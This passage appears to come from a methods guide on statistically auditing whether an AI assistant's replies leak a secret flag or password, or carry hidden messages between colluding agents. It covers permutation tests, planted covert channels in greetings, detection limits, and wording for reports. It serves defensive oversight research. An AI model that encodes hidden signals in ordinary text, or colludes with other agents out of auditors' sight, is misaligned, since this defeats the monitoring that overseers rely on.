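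If planting is impossible, the auditor can group conversations on similar topics and shuffle flags only within each group. *Local permutation tests for conditional independence* explains that the auditor may form the groups after seeing the topics, but before seeing the flags or replies. If the groups are pairs, the auditor ignores pairs in which both or neither of the conversations are flagged, and uses the replies to guess which conversation is flagged in each remaining pair. If the guesses are right much more than half the time and the paired topics really are alike, the replies probably contain information about the flag beyond what the topic provides.

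Two agents that read the same customer's question will give similar replies even if neither influences the other, as Khalaf and colleagues showed with their classifiers. An auditor who suspects that the agents are passing the flag between them therefore can't confirm it just by checking whether their replies match.

To check whether a shared prompt is making two agents' replies match, the auditor can run the prompt twice and compare one agent's reply from the first run with the other agent's reply from the second. These replies cannot have influenced each other, so any match comes from the prompt. To correct for the prompt's effect, the auditor can collect several runs of each prompt and shuffle replies only among runs of the same prompt.

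**The samples depend on each other.** Tossing the coin once per conversation and collecting 19 replies from each of 30 conversations would also give 570 replies, with less effort. But an assistant that opens one reply with "Hello" may tend to do so again in the same conversation. If greetings within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the 570 replies provide only as much information as about 124 independent ones. Treating them as independent raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to about 36%.

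Runs of identical or nearly identical replies are a warning sign. An assistant that always picks the likeliest next word will give the same reply each time it gets the same prompt, so repeating the prompt adds nothing. The auditor should shuffle whole conversations instead of single replies, and report the number of coin tosses as the sample size.

**The training and test data overlap.** A decoder can score well on new replies by memorising its training data if the same customer appears in both sets with the same flag. It may then match the customer to the memorised flag, even if the assistant's wording doesn't depend on the flag. The sign is high accuracy on customers in the training data and accuracy near 50% on new ones. To prevent this, the auditor should split the data by customer before training anything, and draw a new flag for every run.

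**The auditor chooses and tests the feature on the same data.** Suppose the auditor skips the pilot, checks 1,000 yes-or-no features of the 570 replies and reports the one most closely related to the flag. If the features are independent of each other and nothing leaks, the best one will typically have a G² of about 11.5, which gives an apparent leak of 0.015 bits and an apparent p-value of 0.0007. The auditor can recognize this error because the result disappears in new data. An auditor who cannot collect new data can repeat the entire search in every shuffle, then compare the best real feature with the best feature from each shuffle.

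**Running many tests requires a stricter threshold.** Twenty independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false alarm 64% of the time. The simplest correction divides 5% by the number of tests, and it is valid even if the tests are related. For 1,000 tests, each p-value has to be 0.00005 or less. Finding 0.01 bits in a binary feature then takes about 1,730 replies, three times as many as a single test needs. One feature with 1,000 categories would need 8,400, so an auditor who expects the leak to be in one simple feature does better to test the features separately.

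A permutation test can't give a p-value below 1/(m + 1), so this threshold requires at least 19,999 shuffles. Using b/m instead is dangerous because it can give a p-value of zero. Phipson and Smyth describe a study of 30,000 genes with 1,000 shuffles each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will have a p-value of exactly zero, and these stay at zero after any correction for multiple tests. An auditor who tested 30,000 words for a link with the flag would get the same result.

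Checking the data repeatedly as they come in is another form of multiple testing. Ten evenly spaced checks at the 5% level give a false-alarm rate of about 19%. *A Rank-Based Sequential Test of Independence* (2023) presents a test that is valid however often the auditor checks. The test keeps a running measure of the evidence against independence and rejects independence once that measure exceeds 1/α, which is 20 at the 5% level.

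For the planted flag, the auditor can apply the same principle by betting. The auditor starts with a capital of 1 and, for each reply, bets part of it at even odds on whether the account is flagged. If the replies contain no information about the flag, the capital has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20. If the greeting carries 0.01 bits and the auditor bets the best fraction of the capital each time, about 12%, the capital doubles every 100 replies on average and reaches 20 after a little over 430.

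### Controls and the detection limit

Some of these errors are hard to spot in the results, so the auditor also needs runs where the right answer is known.

The auditor checks the statistics by replacing the secret's real flags with shuffled ones and running the whole analysis 200 times. About 10 of the runs should raise a false alarm at the 5% level. Many more than 10 would indicate a mistake, such as counting dependent replies as independent.

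Shuffling doesn't reveal every mistake, however. If the program that stores the replies puts the flag in the file name, and the decoder can read file names, the decoder will succeed on the real flags and fail on the shuffled ones, just as it would with a real leak. To catch this, the auditor tosses the coin and records the flag as usual but leaves it out of the prompt. The flag then can't affect what the assistant writes, so a decoder that still recovers it must be getting it from another source.

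To check whether recent training taught the assistant to reveal the flag, the auditor can give the same questions and flags to the version from before that training. Ordinary models leak too, as Bhardwaj and colleagues found with PINs, so the auditor should expect some dependence in both versions.

The auditor has to test the difference between the trained model and the earlier one directly, because a p-value of 0.03 for the first and 0.20 for the second doesn't show that they differ. If the greeting gives the right answer 55.9% of the time for one model and 50% for the other, detecting the difference with 80% power takes about 1,130 replies from each. That total is four times the number needed to test one model alone.

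An auditor can also use clean control runs to set the alarm threshold when an estimator is biased, as in Ghanem's proposed detector. The auditor needs at least 999 clean runs to hold the false alarm rate to 0.1%, the stricter of Ghanem's two targets. They also have to be sure that these runs are free of collusion.

A planted channel shows what the audit can find. The auditor edits greetings as in the earlier benchmark for estimators, but makes the link much weaker: "Hello" goes with flagged accounts only 55.9% of the time, which is a leak of 0.01 bits. The auditor then runs the complete audit on many edited samples and counts how often it finds the leak, before repeating the exercise with other sizes. For 570 replies and a binary feature, the calculation above predicts:

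| Size of the planted leak | Audits that should find it |
|---|---|
| 0.001 bits | 14% |
| 0.005 bits | 51% |
| 0.01 bits | 80% |
| 0.02 bits | 98% |

If the detection limit is the smallest leak that the audit finds at least 80% of the time, the limit here is 0.01 bits. If the audit finds only 40% of planted leaks of that size, the audit has a fault. For example, the program that reads the greetings may not recognise "Hello there".

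A detection limit applies only to the kind of channel the auditor planted. An audit that can find 0.01 bits in greetings may miss a full bit in the first letters of the sentences. The auditor can plant several kinds of channel and report a limit for each, but no set of them covers every possible channel. Shah and Peters note that even a test of unconditional independence can guarantee power only against certain kinds of dependence.

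### When a decoder never succeeds

Now suppose the secret is a 128-bit password instead of a flag, and a decoder fails to recover it in any of 300 independent runs. If the decoder's true success rate is p, the chance of 300 failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. In general, if a decoder never succeeds in n independent trials, its success rate is at most about 3/n with 95% confidence, or about 4.6/n with 99% confidence.

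The rule makes sense only for secrets that are hard to guess. A decoder that was wrong about a one-bit flag 300 times in a row would be as informative as one that was always right, because the auditor could reverse its answers.

The limit may also be too weak to reassure the bank. If the assistant handles 10,000 conversations a day, a rate of 1% would expose 100 passwords a day. To show that the rate is at most one in a million, the auditor would need about three million runs without a recovery. The runs also have to resemble real use. Three hundred polite questions about opening hours don't test what happens when a customer tries to trick the assistant.

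Above all, the limit applies only to the decoder that the auditor used. Trying more decoders helps, and needn't raise the limit. If the auditor runs ten decoders on each of the 300 replies and none succeeds, the chance that at least one of the ten succeeds on a new reply is still at most about 1%. But this limit doesn't apply to any other decoder, or to partial recovery of the password.

### What the auditor can write

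A report should state how many independent draws of the secret the audit used, when the auditor chose the feature or decoder, how many others they tried, and what access they had. It should also give the detection limit for each planted channel. Without that limit, a reader can't tell whether a null result means the leak is small or the audit was too weak to find it.

Sometimes an audit gives no usable result, because the auditor lacked access, a control failed or the design could not answer the question. The auditor should report this, so that readers don't mistake a missing result for a null result. The table gives example wording for each of the three claims. The numbers of probes and training runs in it are illustrative.

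| Claim | Result | Supported | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden knowledge | Positive | "A probe given the text and activations predicted the flag better than our best decoder of the text alone." | "The model uses the flag and is hiding it." |
| Hidden knowledge | Null | "Linear probes trained on 5,000 runs found nothing in the activations beyond what our decoders found in the text. The detection limit was 0.01 bits for a planted linear signal." | "The model does not know the flag." |
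| Hidden knowledge | Missing | "We had no access to the activations and did not test this claim." | "We found no hidden knowledge." |
| Hidden message | Positive | "With the task fixed before we drew the flag, the replies depended on the flag in a way that the specified content does not explain." | "The model is sending coded messages." |
| Hidden message | Null | "We found no dependence on the flag beyond the specified content. The detection limit was 0.01 bits for a signal in the greeting." | "The replies contain no hidden message." |
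| Hidden message | Missing | "We had only real customer records and could not separate the flag from the topic." | "The dependence we saw is harmless." |
| Leakage | Positive | "The greeting predicted the flag in 56% of 570 independent replies. The true rate is at least 52%, with 95% confidence." | "The replies leak only 0.0016 bits." |
| Leakage | Null | "None of our ten decoders recovered a password in 300 runs. Their combined success rate on similar conversations is at most 1%, with 95% confidence." | "The assistant does not leak passwords." |
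| Leakage | Missing | "The audit failed to find the leak we planted, so its other results are not informative." | "The audit found no leak." |
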